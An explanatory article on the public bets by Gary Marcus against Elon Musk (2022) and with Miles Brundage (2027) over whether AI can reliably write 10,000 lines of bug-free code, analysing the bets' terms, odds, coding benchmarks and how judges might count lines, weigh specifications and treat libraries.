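# The bets that AI could not write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2027 or 2029: what they say, how to judge them and how they stand

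## What was bet, by whom and on what terms

Two public wagers on the limits of AI contain the same sentence about software, called the coding item here. It requires AI to reliably write a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines from instructions in ordinary language. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry's forecasts, listed it in an open letter to Elon Musk in May 2022 as one of five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029 (the 2022 offer). In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made it one of ten tasks in a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027 (the 2027 bet). Musk never answered the offer, so only the 2027 bet obliges anyone to pay.

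Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. Ernest Davis, a professor of computer science there, worked out the criteria for the 2022 offer with him. They also wrote the book *Rebooting AI* and, in 2023, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, a reply to two researchers who argued that AI was already general. Musk is the chief executive of Tesla. Brundage spent six years at OpenAI, at the end as its senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI. He now runs AVERI, a nonprofit institute he launched in January 2026 to press for outside audits of the leading AI companies' models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

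### The 2022 offer to Musk

On 30 May 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. The term, usually shortened to AGI, stands for AI with something like the breadth of human intelligence, as opposed to a program that only plays chess. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, published the next day, called the term too vague to bet on. His own definition was an intelligence that is "flexible and general", and at least about as resourceful and reliable as that of people. That is still not something one can check, so he added five predictions. In 2029, he wrote, AI will not be able to:

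1. watch a film and tell you accurately what is going on, who the characters are and what drives them;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in a kitchen it has not seen before;
4. write the kind of program that the coding item describes;
5. take proofs from the mathematical literature, whichever ones you like, and put them into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

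Marcus adapted the list from criteria that he and Davis had just written at the request of someone working with Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. He ordered it from what most people find easiest to what takes a high degree of expertise, and the coding item is fourth. Marcus returned to the list in 2023 in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, when Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed defining AGI as a system that does better than a typical person at virtually all the mental tasks people typically do. Marcus objected that ordinary untrained people could manage three of his five items but not the other two. The coding item must be one of those two, since the average person cannot write 10,000 lines of working code and was never the standard for that item.

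Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five tasks in 2029; otherwise Marcus would. Marcus proposed a stake of $100,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) described the next few days in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Vivek Wadhwa, a writer on technology, matched the sum, other experts joined, and the pool grew to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the wager on his website beside an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor.

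All of that money was on Marcus's side. He thought it would be "terrific fun" if Musk responded, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence. Should companies care?*, but two weeks after the letter, *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), a post on the forecasting of current events at Astral Codex Ten, still described the bet as purely hypothetical. In 2023 Marcus reported in *AGI will not happen in your lifetime* that there was still no word. Marcus had asked Musk to get in touch so that the two could agree on ground rules. They never did, so the 2022 offer has no judges, no procedure for settling disputes and no explanation of its terms beyond the wording of the letter. Unless somebody takes the other side before 2029, a verdict then will only show whether Marcus predicted well.

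Marcus has changed the offer once. In June 2024 he added a clarification that a single system must manage the three tasks, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". The change fits the spirit of the letter, which was about generality from the start, but the 2022 text had no such condition, and adding it makes the offer harder to beat. It also makes the offer differ from the forecasts that grew up around it. Within two weeks of the letter, Matthew Barnett had put all five items on Metaculus as separate questions, each judged independently of the others, as the page for the cooking item shows (Barnett, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, which lists the coding item as a neighbouring question).

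The date remains slightly ambiguous because "in 2029" could mean the first day of the year or the last. *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a prediction market on the coding item, addresses this by using the end of the year, which seems the natural reading for a task to be done "in" a year.

Marcus offered Musk another bet in April 2024. Musk had just guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the sum to $10 million. Marcus then offered Musk the larger bet in a second open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not answer that one either. A few days later Marcus published a longer list of things he doubted AI could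 do by the end of 2025, from babysitting to Nobel-calibre science. The list did not include programming, but most of the tasks in the bet with Brundage came from it.

### The 2027 bet with Brundage

Marcus and Brundage set out their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI systems can perform at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both accept that eight out of ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as work for human experts, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do.

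| | Task | Level | Marcus's earlier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new mainstream film, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | 2022 and 2024 |
| 2 | Answer questions about new novels, beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | 2022 |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adult | 2024 |
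| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | 2024 |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases | Expert | 2024 |
| 6 | The coding item | Expert | 2022 |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human involvement | Human limit | 2024 |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, likewise | Human limit | 2024 |
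| 9 | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, likewise | Human limit | 2024 |
| 10 | Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can verify | Human limit | 2022 |

The last column is based on a comparison of the wording. Marcus and Brundage date the two source lists to 2023 and 2024, but 2023 is probably a mistake, because the coding item appears word for word in the May 2022 letter. They dropped every task that needs a body, such as cooking, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and neither man wanted the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

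A panel of judges decides the bet. Marcus and Brundage must agree on its members, whom the post does not name. The judges have broad discretion. They can consult anyone they like, take months over a decision, and form their own view of how general a successful system is. In the comments under the bet, a reader asked what a machine should make of a film with a deliberately unclear plot. One of the bettors replied that he was not a judge, but that he thought a great answer would weigh the considerations on each side. So the parties expect the judges to use common sense where the wording is unclear.

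The test Marcus and Brundage set is whether each task is technically feasible by the end of 2027 at modest cost. They suggest about $1 million of compute, meaning the processor time that runs the AI, and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task can count even if no company has attempted it for lack of a market. This helps Brundage considerably on the coding item, because he can argue from what a small team with that budget could produce and does not have to find an existing program that satisfies every clause. He would still need evidence, and the best evidence would be a program that somebody had actually produced within the budget. Marcus and Brundage introduce the figures with "say", so a judge need not reject a project that cost $1.1 million, but $20 million would be too far over.

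The terms are less clear about how the ten person-weeks may be spent. Setting up the AI for the task must be allowed, or the figure would have no purpose, but it is harder to say whether a person may also spend some of that time repairing the program. The condition "with little or no human involvement" precedes the tasks on books, screenplays and discoveries, but not the coding task. This could mean that a programmer may help, or equally that Marcus saw no need for the condition because a task that starts from a non-expert's instructions already excludes expert help.

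Marcus and Brundage do not accept ten completely separate systems, one for each task. They allow some tailoring, reasoning that nobody expects a person to write a prize-winning screenplay without ever having seen a film. The cost of adapting the system must be reasonable, and the result must not be a system custom-built for a single task.

How this applies to programming depends on how AI now writes software. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, which may be code. On its own it cannot run the code it writes. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can write, run, test and revise code by itself. The model's output includes a request for an action, such as creating a file or starting a test. Ordinary software carries out the action and feeds the result, perhaps an error message, back into the model as text. The model then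 produces the next request, and the loop continues until the agent stops or the budget runs out. The software around the model is called the harness, and it also provides the tools, the tests, the standing instructions and some form of memory for jobs too long for the model to take in at once. With a different harness, the same model can play a video game or search case law.

A harness for programming is therefore a kind of tailoring. It seems permissible, because the same harness works for many different programs and engineers can adapt it within ten person-weeks. A harness that includes the design of one particular program, along with thousands of tests for that program alone, is much closer to the bespoke system that Marcus and Brundage exclude. The judges would have to draw a line between those cases. The 2022 offer is even harder to judge, because Marcus wrote only "a single system"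 and did not say whether one model in two harnesses counts as one system or two.

The 2027 bet has also been amended. One amendment requires biographies and obituaries to match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. Another makes the proof task easier, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it with Davis, who had formulated it. The AI must now get proofs right in all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics. The proofs are limited to those whose theorems and definitions are already in computer-readable libraries or can be found with a limited amount of further reading. The judges still make the final decision.

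Nobody did the same for the coding item. One reader of the post asked for a better specification of it, arguing that an operating system kernel is far harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and that 10,000 lines in one programming language can hold hundreds of times as much logic as in another. Another reader worried that a system might produce one good result by luck, which the bettor could pick out and present as proof. Both complaints are fair. For the coding item, the word "reliably" partly addresses the worry about luck, but the item gives no number for it.

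### What the odds imply

The stakes fix how sure Brundage has to be for the bet to make sense to him. Let p be the probability that AI manages at least eight of the tasks. Brundage then gains $2,000 with probability p and loses $20,000 with probability 1 − p. He breaks even where

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p), so that p = 20,000 / 22,000 = 10/11, or about 91%.

Each man has pledged to donate his own stake to charity whoever wins, so charities receive $22,000 either way, and the winner chooses which ones. Without the bet, Brundage could direct his own $20,000. With it, he directs $22,000 if he wins and nothing if he loses, so he still breaks even at a 10/11 chance of winning, where 22,000 × p = 20,000. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a much lower chance, 17%, in January 2025.

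The same stakes are attractive to Marcus if he thinks his chance of winning is above one in eleven, about 9%, so he could accept them whether he thought he would probably lose or was certain he would win. Marcus and Brundage added a note saying that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

The 91% probability is needed for the whole bet, not for the coding item alone. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need a probability of about 89% for the chance of eight or more successes to reach 91%. The tasks are not independent, since an advance in one will often help with another, and they are not equally likely, since a discovery of Nobel calibre is surely less likely than a sound summary of a film. Still, the calculation gives a rough idea of how little slack the two permitted failures provide.

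The coding task does not decide either wager by itself. It changes the result of the 2027 bet only if AI completes exactly seven of the other nine tasks, and that of the 2022 offer only if AI completes exactly two of the other four.

### The coding item, clause by clause

The AI must "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" and do so "from natural language specification or by interactions with a non-expert user". A rider in square brackets adds that "gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count." Both wagers use this wording, so a judge must check the same five conditions in each, though the other terms differ.

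"Reliably" describes the system, and a single flawless program would show that the system can succeed but not how often. Marcus did not say how often it must succeed. The only such figure in the 2027 bet is the 20 out of 20 for a different task, the amended one on proofs.

"Bug-free" applies to each program the system delivers. A bug is behaviour that departs from the program's specification, which states what the program must do. People can write a specification in ordinary language or in a formal notation, where every expression has an exact mathematical meaning. An ordinary-language instruction to list customers by surname does not settle whether "de Vries" belongs under D or V, whereas a formal specification would have to. If the program files the name under D and the user wanted V, it is not obvious that the program has a bug. The coding item calls for instructions in ordinary language,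 so they can be ambiguous in this way.

The only number in the sentence is the length, 10,000 lines, which would fill 200 pages at 50 lines per page. That is a long program for one person to write but a small one for commercial software. Marcus did not specify a programming language or type of program, or say whether blank lines and comments count.

The AI may get its instructions from a written specification or from conversation with a non-expert user, and the "or" means that one is enough. The 2022 offer is worded negatively but has the same effect, because Marcus predicted that AI would not manage the task by either route, and success by one would defeat that prediction. A judge can check the program against a written specification. A conversation may leave only a series of requests and corrections from a user who could not have written a technical specification and may change their mind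 halfway.

The condition about libraries concerns who wrote the code. A library is ready-made code that programmers reuse, for example to draw a chart or open a network connection. Nearly every modern program uses libraries, so Marcus can hardly have meant to forbid them all. He presumably wanted to exclude a program whose 10,000 lines are mostly other people's, joined by a little of the AI's own code.

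## Why critics in 2022 expected the coding item to hold

When Marcus published the coding item, the best code-writing models produced programs of a few lines, or at most a few dozen, and many of those were wrong. These results would have supported his prediction well, but he did not use them. In his letter to Musk, he gave no separate argument about programming, so the coding item rests on his general argument that AI was further off than Musk thought.

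### The argument of the letter

His main target was deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. It trains a neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, by changing those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Four of Marcus's premises could matter for code:

1. Everyday situations supply plenty of data and unusual ones very little, so systems that learn from data do well on common cases and badly on rare ones.
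2. Nobody has a good method for building complex cognitive systems. Engineers add patch upon patch, and often create one problem while solving another.
3. Nobody understands deep learning well enough to debug it like ordinary software. When a network fails, its makers can do little except add data or layers and train it again.
4. Verification, meaning proof that a program is correct, might eventually help, but deep learning does not yet have the tools for writing verifiable code.

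Marcus also made two points that have little to do with programming. He noted that Musk had said in 2015, and in most years since, that self-driving cars were two years away, and he stressed how broad intelligence is.

The premise about rare cases applies best to code. Marcus's examples were physical, such as driverless cars that cope with clear weather in Palo Alto but not with snow. A long program also has to handle unusual situations, like an empty file, the 29th of February, or two people saving the same record at once. A model trained mostly on ordinary code might handle the usual cases and miss these. However, a situation that seldom arises when a program runs can still be common in training text, because programmers often write about problems such as leap years. A programmer can also test a thousand strange inputs in a second, while a car maker has to wait for snow. The premise therefore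 supports the coding item only if networks stay weak on rare cases despite more data and testing, which is close to the claim that neural networks alone are not enough. Marcus believed that claim, although he did not think rare cases were "a literally unsolvable problem".

Marcus was thinking of the engineers who build AI, but patching is a problem in any large program, with or without neural networks. Changing how a program stores dates, for example, can break its invoices. Such side effects make 10,000 bug-free lines hard for people too. They are a weaker reason to expect AI in particular to fail, because human teams limit the damage by rerunning their tests after every change, and an AI can do the same.

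Marcus's point about debugging hardly applies to the code a model writes. He contrasted deep learning with "classical programming", where you can think through what the program is doing. But the code a model writes is classical programming, and a person or another program can read, run and correct it, however obscure the network is. The obscurity matters if you want to stop the model from repeating a mistake. Even then, the argument depends on retraining failing to fix the mistake, which is again the claim that neural networks are not enough.

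Marcus's point about verification is less clear. If he meant that nobody can prove a neural network will behave correctly, it has little bearing on the coding item, for the same reason. If he meant that networks could not write programs along with proofs that those programs are correct, it bears directly on the item, because such a proof would be the best evidence that a program has no bugs. Even on this second reading, neural networks need not be insufficient, because a network can use ordinary proof-checking software as a tool.

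This leaves a gap in the argument, because the prediction is about what AI will do, and an AI may combine a neural network with anything else. Marcus had himself recommended treating deep learning as one tool among many. Even if he was right that networks alone cannot write 10,000 bug-free lines, a network with a compiler, a test suite and a proof checker might, and he later argued that coding agents vindicate him. His conclusion about 2029 therefore also depended on time, and he did argue that seven years might well be too short to invent the missing tools and get them out of the laboratory. For programming, though, many of those tools already existed. Compilers, which translate code into a form the machine can run and reject some faulty code on the way, had been in use for decades.

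### What code models could do

Test results from the time support the coding item better than the letter does. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public Python code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems they wrote. Brundage, who later bet against Marcus, was a co-author. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function, a small self-contained piece of a program, and a short description of what it should do. The model writes the rest. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, which takes a single line of code. A solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests for that problem, 7.7 on average.

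Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts, at least one program passed for 70.2% of them. To estimate such figures, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c programs that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random all fail. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain success rate. This is the figure to use for judging "reliably" in the coding item, because a user who gets 100 programs, one of them right, still has to find out which one.

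Whole programs were harder for language models. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from programming websites and sorted them into introductory, interview and competition levels. An introductory problem might ask for the number of vowels in a string, while competition problems match the hardest school and university contests. Their main score, strict accuracy, is the share of problems for which the model's program passes every test. GPT-3, then the best-known language model, solved three problems out of 5,000. No model they tested solved any competition problem.

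DeepMind's AlphaCode did much better less than a year later, mostly by generating far more attempts. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that the system wrote up to a million programs for one problem and ran them on the few example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated more than 99%. It grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on further inputs and submitted one from each of the largest groups, up to ten in total. In ten contests on the website Codeforces, each with over 5,000 participants, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. This was still an achievement because entrants in such contests are self-selected, and Li and colleagues believed that no computer system had competed at that level before.

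| Problem set | Typical solution | Model | Attempts per problem | Solved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 148.5 characters | Codex | 1 | 28.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| APPS, introductory | 18 lines (all levels) | Codex | 1 | 4.14% | Chen and colleagues |
| APPS, competition | as above | GPT-Neo | 1 | 0.00% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| APPS, competition | as above | Codex | 1 | 0.02% | Chen and colleagues |
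| APPS, competition | as above | AlphaCode, small version | 5, chosen from 50,000 | 7.75% | Li and colleagues |
| CodeContests (from Codeforces) | 606 characters | AlphaCode | 10, chosen from 1,000,000 | 34.2% | Li and colleagues |

The solution lengths in characters are medians, and the 18 lines are a mean.

Even these scores were too high, because a wrong program can pass every test when there are only a few. Li and colleagues took 50 problems each from HumanEval and APPS that a small version of AlphaCode had apparently solved, and read one passing program for each. They found that 30% of the HumanEval programs and 60% of the APPS programs were wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed the problem but thought it minor. They found that GPT-Neo had passed 12 of the APPS problems that have only two tests, and that 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. They then divided the 8 by all of the nearly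 900 two-test problems, which gave a rate below 1%. That rate is a fair measure of how much the errors distort the overall score, but someone deciding whether a passing program is free of bugs needs the share of passing programs that were wrong, which was 8 out of 12.

Later work on HumanEval also supported the critics' expectation. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to the same problems, and single-attempt scores fell by up to 19.3%.

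### From a function to a program

A 10,000-line program is more than 500 times as long as the average APPS solution. AlphaCode could not have written a program that long, because its output was limited to 768 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). If a line takes about ten tokens, that is fewer than 80 lines.

The greater difficulty is that errors accumulate. Suppose a program consists of 500 pieces of 20 lines, and a model gets each piece right with probability q, independently of the others. The whole program is then correct with probability q⁵⁰⁰. If q is 99%, far above anything Codex achieved, the result is 0.7%. For an even chance of a correct program, q has to be about 99.86%.

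In a small-scale test, Chen and colleagues made up 13 simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case or removing every third character, and asked Codex to write functions that perform several in a row. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. At a factor of two, ten more operations would cut it about a thousandfold. They remarked that a human programmer who can chain two such operations can chain any number. This was probably the best evidence available to a critic in 2022, because it suggested that the models lacked an ability that beginners have and that the gap would widen as programs got longer.

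More attempts would not have closed the gap. When AlphaCode generated a million programs per problem instead of a thousand, its success rate on contest problems rose only from 21.0% to 34.2%.

Writing a long program is also a different kind of work. The description in a HumanEval problem says almost exactly what to write. Li and colleagues compared writing such snippets to translation, whereas writing a whole program requires working out how to do the task. In a program of 10,000 lines, somebody also has to decide what the parts are and what each may assume about the others. Two functions can each work as intended and still fail together, for example because one returns a price in cents and the other expects euros. Codex sometimes called functions that did not exist, and it struggled with descriptions of whole systems. Contest problems also come with a precise statement and worked examples,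 which a non-expert user is unlikely to provide.

However, the q⁵⁰⁰ calculation leaves out repair. Suppose a model writes only 90% of the pieces correctly but finds and fixes 99% of the faulty ones. One piece in a thousand remains wrong, and the chance of a completely correct program is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Without repair, it would be effectively zero. Codex and AlphaCode wrote each program in one go, without revising it, so their scores were a poor guide to what a system that tests and corrects its own work could do. Length is no longer the obstacle either, since Claude Opus 4.7 has, according to the research group Epoch AI, rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit whose original runs to about 16,000 lines.

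### Other forecasts, and a bet with a score

Many AI researchers were at least as cautious as Marcus. In the summer of 2022 Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, asked several hundred of them when AI would reach various milestones. Their median answer was 2025 for writing Python code for algorithms like quicksort, a standard way to sort a list that takes perhaps ten lines. Alexander judged in *Through a Glass Darkly* that AI had already done this in 2021. Forecasters on Metaculus expected faster progress. Astral Codex Ten reported that their June 2022 estimates for Marcus's five tasks suggested Musk would probably win the bet if he took it, though not necessarily with a single system doing all the tasks.

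Matthew Barnett, who put those questions on Metaculus, had offered a bet jointly with Tamay Besiroglu two months earlier. They were responding to a post that gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven events, and the two bet that no more than one would happen by the deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and wanted odds of three to one in their favour for 1 January 2030. The events included high scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that can do the dishes.

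The coding event was a score above 80% on the competition-level problems of APPS in top-1 strict accuracy, which means that the model submits one program per problem and the program must pass every test. A public document had to report the result. Scores did not count if the model had seen any of the test problems in training or if its makers had broken the benchmark's rules. Codex had solved 3.04% of these problems with one submission each, chosen from 1,000 programs using the example tests, so 80% must have looked far off. The median forecast was 2027 on Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), a question about coding problems with the same threshold and one try at each.

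The APPS condition is far easier to judge than the coding item, since it specifies a number, a fixed set of problems and a definition of success. No judge has to decide what "reliably" means. But it measures a different ability, because a contest problem can require more ingenuity than anything in a 10,000-line payroll system and still have a solution that fits on a page. A model could pass 80% on APPS and be unable to keep a long program consistent, or the reverse.

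Tomás B. took the bet at $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger took it at $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December, both years before the deadlines. Barnett conceded because he expected to lose, though he did not think he had lost yet, so we cannot infer from his concession whether any model had met the coding condition. In a retrospective, he criticized almost all of the seven events. On APPS, he wrote that he had missed the AlphaCode paper's finding that programs could pass all the tests without being correct. This hurt his side of the bet, because a model could score 80% on such tests even if far fewer than 80% of its programs were correct. Marcus's wording avoids this problem, because an incorrect program is not bug-free even if it passes its tests, but the judges have to find the bugs themselves.

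## Deciding which programs qualify: length, instructions, libraries and human help

Before looking for bugs, a judge has to decide whether a program qualifies. The clauses on length, instructions and libraries can each be read in more than one way. The coding item does not mention human help, but a judge can hardly ignore it.

Lenient readings that might each be defensible can together make the task much easier than the one Marcus had in mind. For example, a program might reach 10,000 lines only if comments count, after an expert supplied the tests and a programmer stepped in whenever the agent got stuck. But a judge who always chose the strictest reading would exclude nearly all the software that people write.

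### Length

A physical line is a line as it appears on the screen. A logical line, or statement, is one complete instruction, however many physical lines it spans. *Software Size Measurement* (Park, 1992), a guide from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, gives an example that takes up 15 physical lines in one layout and 10 in another but has nine statements in both.

This small invented program, in the language Python, works out the fine for a late library book:

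```
# Late fees for a library.
# Fees are in cents.

DAILY_FEE = 20

def late_fee(
    days_late,
    is_child,
):
    if is_child:
        return 0

    return days_late * DAILY_FEE

# Tests
assert late_fee(3, False) == 60
assert late_fee(3, True) == 0
```

The lines that start with # are comments, or notes for human readers, and the computer ignores them. The last two lines are tests, which check the program but do nothing for the library.

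| What you count | Lines |
|---|---|
| Every physical line | 17 |
| The same without blank lines | 13 |
| Without blank lines or comments | 10 |
| Without blank lines, comments or tests | 8 |
| Statements, without tests | 5 |

At that ratio, a file of 10,000 physical lines would contain about 2,900 statements. Park warned that people could easily misunderstand a reported program size by a factor of three or more. When he asked several audiences how many physical lines a short program had, the answers varied widely, even though everyone in one audience used the same method of estimating costs from program length.

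Generated code can distort the count far more. Suppose the library charges nothing for Sundays, and the agent writes a five-line script that prints every Sunday of the next ten years as a separate line of Python. The program grows by about 520 lines. In Park's view, whether to count the script or its output often depends on which one people will maintain. Here people will maintain the script, so the judge should add five lines to the count.

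For the coding item, the best measure is probably physical lines, excluding blank lines, comments, tests, generated code and code that never runs. Physical lines fit the wording, and Park recommended starting with them because programmers disagree about where a statement begins and ends. He also advised running the code through an automatic formatter first, which removes most layout tricks. The software consultancy QSM says that both kinds of count normally leave out blank lines and comments, and that consistency matters much more than the exact definition. To be consistent, a judge would need to fix the rule before seeing the program.

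No counting rule prevents padding, however. COSMIC's *How to measure software* points out that an experienced programmer may need only a few lines where a beginner needs many. A minimum length therefore favours the beginner. AI models differ in the same way. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had six models rebuild 480 open-source projects from descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8's versions had 981% as many lines as the originals and GPT-5.5's had 155%, yet the two models passed almost the same share of the tests, 38.2% and 37.2%. At those rates, a task on which Opus 4.8 just reached 10,000 lines would take GPT-5.5 about 1,600. The extra lines must also be free of bugs, but a thousand nearly identical lines that each store one number are unlikely to contain any.

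A judge can avoid most of this by choosing a task that has taken competent programmers well over 10,000 lines. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an AI has to reproduce existing programs without seeing their code. One of them is gotree, the bioinformatics toolkit, which has about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands. An agent cannot provide all those commands with a few hundred lines and some filler, but it might do so in 9,000 lines. It would then fail the coding item for being concise, which would be an absurd way to decide a bet about ability. An original of 30,000 lines would leave room for a compact solution and for most disagreements about how to count lines. Benchmarks already include programs this large. The originals in ICAE-Bench average about 35,500 lines, and *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), another collection of rebuilding tasks, draws on Python projects of up to 120,000.

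COSMIC prefers to measure functional size, meaning how much the software does for its users. That could help a judge compare possible tasks, but it cannot replace the line count the bettors agreed on.

*In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* would accept an AI that can write a website or a standard machine-learning program, even if it could not write highly secure code or an efficient optimizing compiler. The same standard seems fair for the 2027 bet, since Marcus and Brundage classed the coding item as work for human experts, and few experts could write all four kinds of program.

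### Instructions

An agent's instructions might be a short prompt, a long written specification, a published standard or a set of tests. The short prompt is the closest to everyday language, but it is the least useful to a judge. If someone asks for "an accounting program for a small shop" and the agent leaves out sales tax, it is hard to say whether that is a bug. For each of their projects, Peng and colleagues wrote a full document, averaging 6,764 tokens, and a vague request, averaging 276. The vague version left slightly more than 20 points unclear per project. A short prompt therefore makes the coding item too easy if the judge accepts whatever the agent built, and unfair if the judge expected something specific.

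A long specification avoids both problems. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents an empty folder and two documents. The first describes what the program must do in normal cases, in edge cases and when something goes wrong. The second, an interface contract, fixes the names and formats through which people and other programs will use it. One project, for instance, is a program that reads configuration files. Its users must be able to choose how it converts decimal numbers without affecting whole numbers, and the contract gives the exact form of the command for this.

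Few non-experts could write such a contract, but that does not disqualify it, because the coding item mentions a non-expert only for the other route, conversation. An expert may therefore write the specification, but it should describe the program's behaviour and leave the design to the AI, as Yang and colleagues did. An expert who explains in English what every function does and how the functions fit together has already done most of the programming.

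A published standard, such as the definition of a programming language, is a long specification written for another purpose, so neither bettor can have slanted it. It usually contains some formal notation, for example to define the grammar, but a judge should accept it because most of it is ordinary prose. Several of the Zero2Repo projects follow public standards, including one for web addresses. The drawback is that popular standards have many public implementations, which a model has probably seen in training.

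MirrorCode uses a different kind of specification, an existing program whose output the AI must match exactly, so there is very little room to dispute whether the AI has met it. For example, Epoch AI reports that the best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. But a program's behaviour is not natural language, so these results are better evidence about length than about instructions.

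An expert's test suite is code that runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers, so it is not a natural-language specification either. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) separates the specification, written in natural language, from the test suite that checks whether a program meets it. The six coding agents in that study could implement specifications that they could not test properly. An expert who supplies the tests may therefore be doing part of the job that the agent could not.

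Tests can also help the agent a lot. When Peng and colleagues gave the model GLM-5.1 ready-to-run example tests on 50 of the smaller ICAE-Bench projects, its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. Without these test files, the model could still get the same examples by asking for them, so most of the gain probably came from being able to run them immediately.

Customers sometimes provide tests, which is a reason to allow them. The market's author would allow them, along with follow-up questions and several submissions, treating the AI like a consultant hired for a 10,000-line project. A sensible compromise is to include worked examples in the specification and let the agent write as many tests as it likes, while the judge keeps the expert's tests hidden for the final check. Every hidden test must then follow from the written text, or the agent has to guess. Peng and colleagues had Claude Opus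 4.8 build each project from the full document, examined the tests it failed, and corrected any errors they found in the tests or the document.

The conversation route by definition lets the AI ask questions. On the written route, the coding item neither allows nor forbids them, and a human contractor would certainly ask some. If the judge allows questions, the answers become part of the specification, and a program that contradicts an answer has a bug. The risk is that the person answering supplies the expertise. In ICAE-Bench, a language model played the user and could answer only from a prepared file, which kept it from inventing requirements midway. But the file covered technical matters such as interfaces and program structure, so the simulated user was hardly a non-expert. To test the conversation route properly, a judge needs a user who knows what the program should do but not how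 to build it.

Letting the AI ask many questions probably does little to weaken the test. When Peng and colleagues raised GLM-5.1's limit from 8 questions to 16, its pass rate rose from 22.9% to 37.4%, but it fell to 34.4% with a limit of 24. Across the full set of projects, GPT-5.5 uncovered 73.7% of the hidden details but passed only 37.2% of the tests. Newer models may make better use of the answers, but they would still have to write the program.

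### Libraries

The strictest reading of "gluing" would rule out any program containing code that the AI did not write itself, which covers practically every modern program. The market's author wondered whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly, a language close to the processor's instructions, and decided to ignore the gluing condition.

A judge could instead allow only the standard library that comes with a programming language. Park's reason for treating it separately was that most people see such code as part of the programmer's environment, not the product. This reading would exclude most web applications and nearly all machine-learning software, because programmers build those on other people's frameworks. Compilers, file converters and many command-line tools would still qualify. The reading would also be stricter for some languages than others, since Python's standard library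 can fetch a web page and query a database, but C's can't do either.

The most lenient of the three readings, which the market's author adopted, allows programs to use libraries as much as ordinary programmers do, and would exclude only those that rely on them unusually heavily. This suits a task meant for human experts, who use libraries constantly. But a sensible programmer who needs a spreadsheet inside an application will import a finished one if it exists, and then someone else has written the hardest part of the program.

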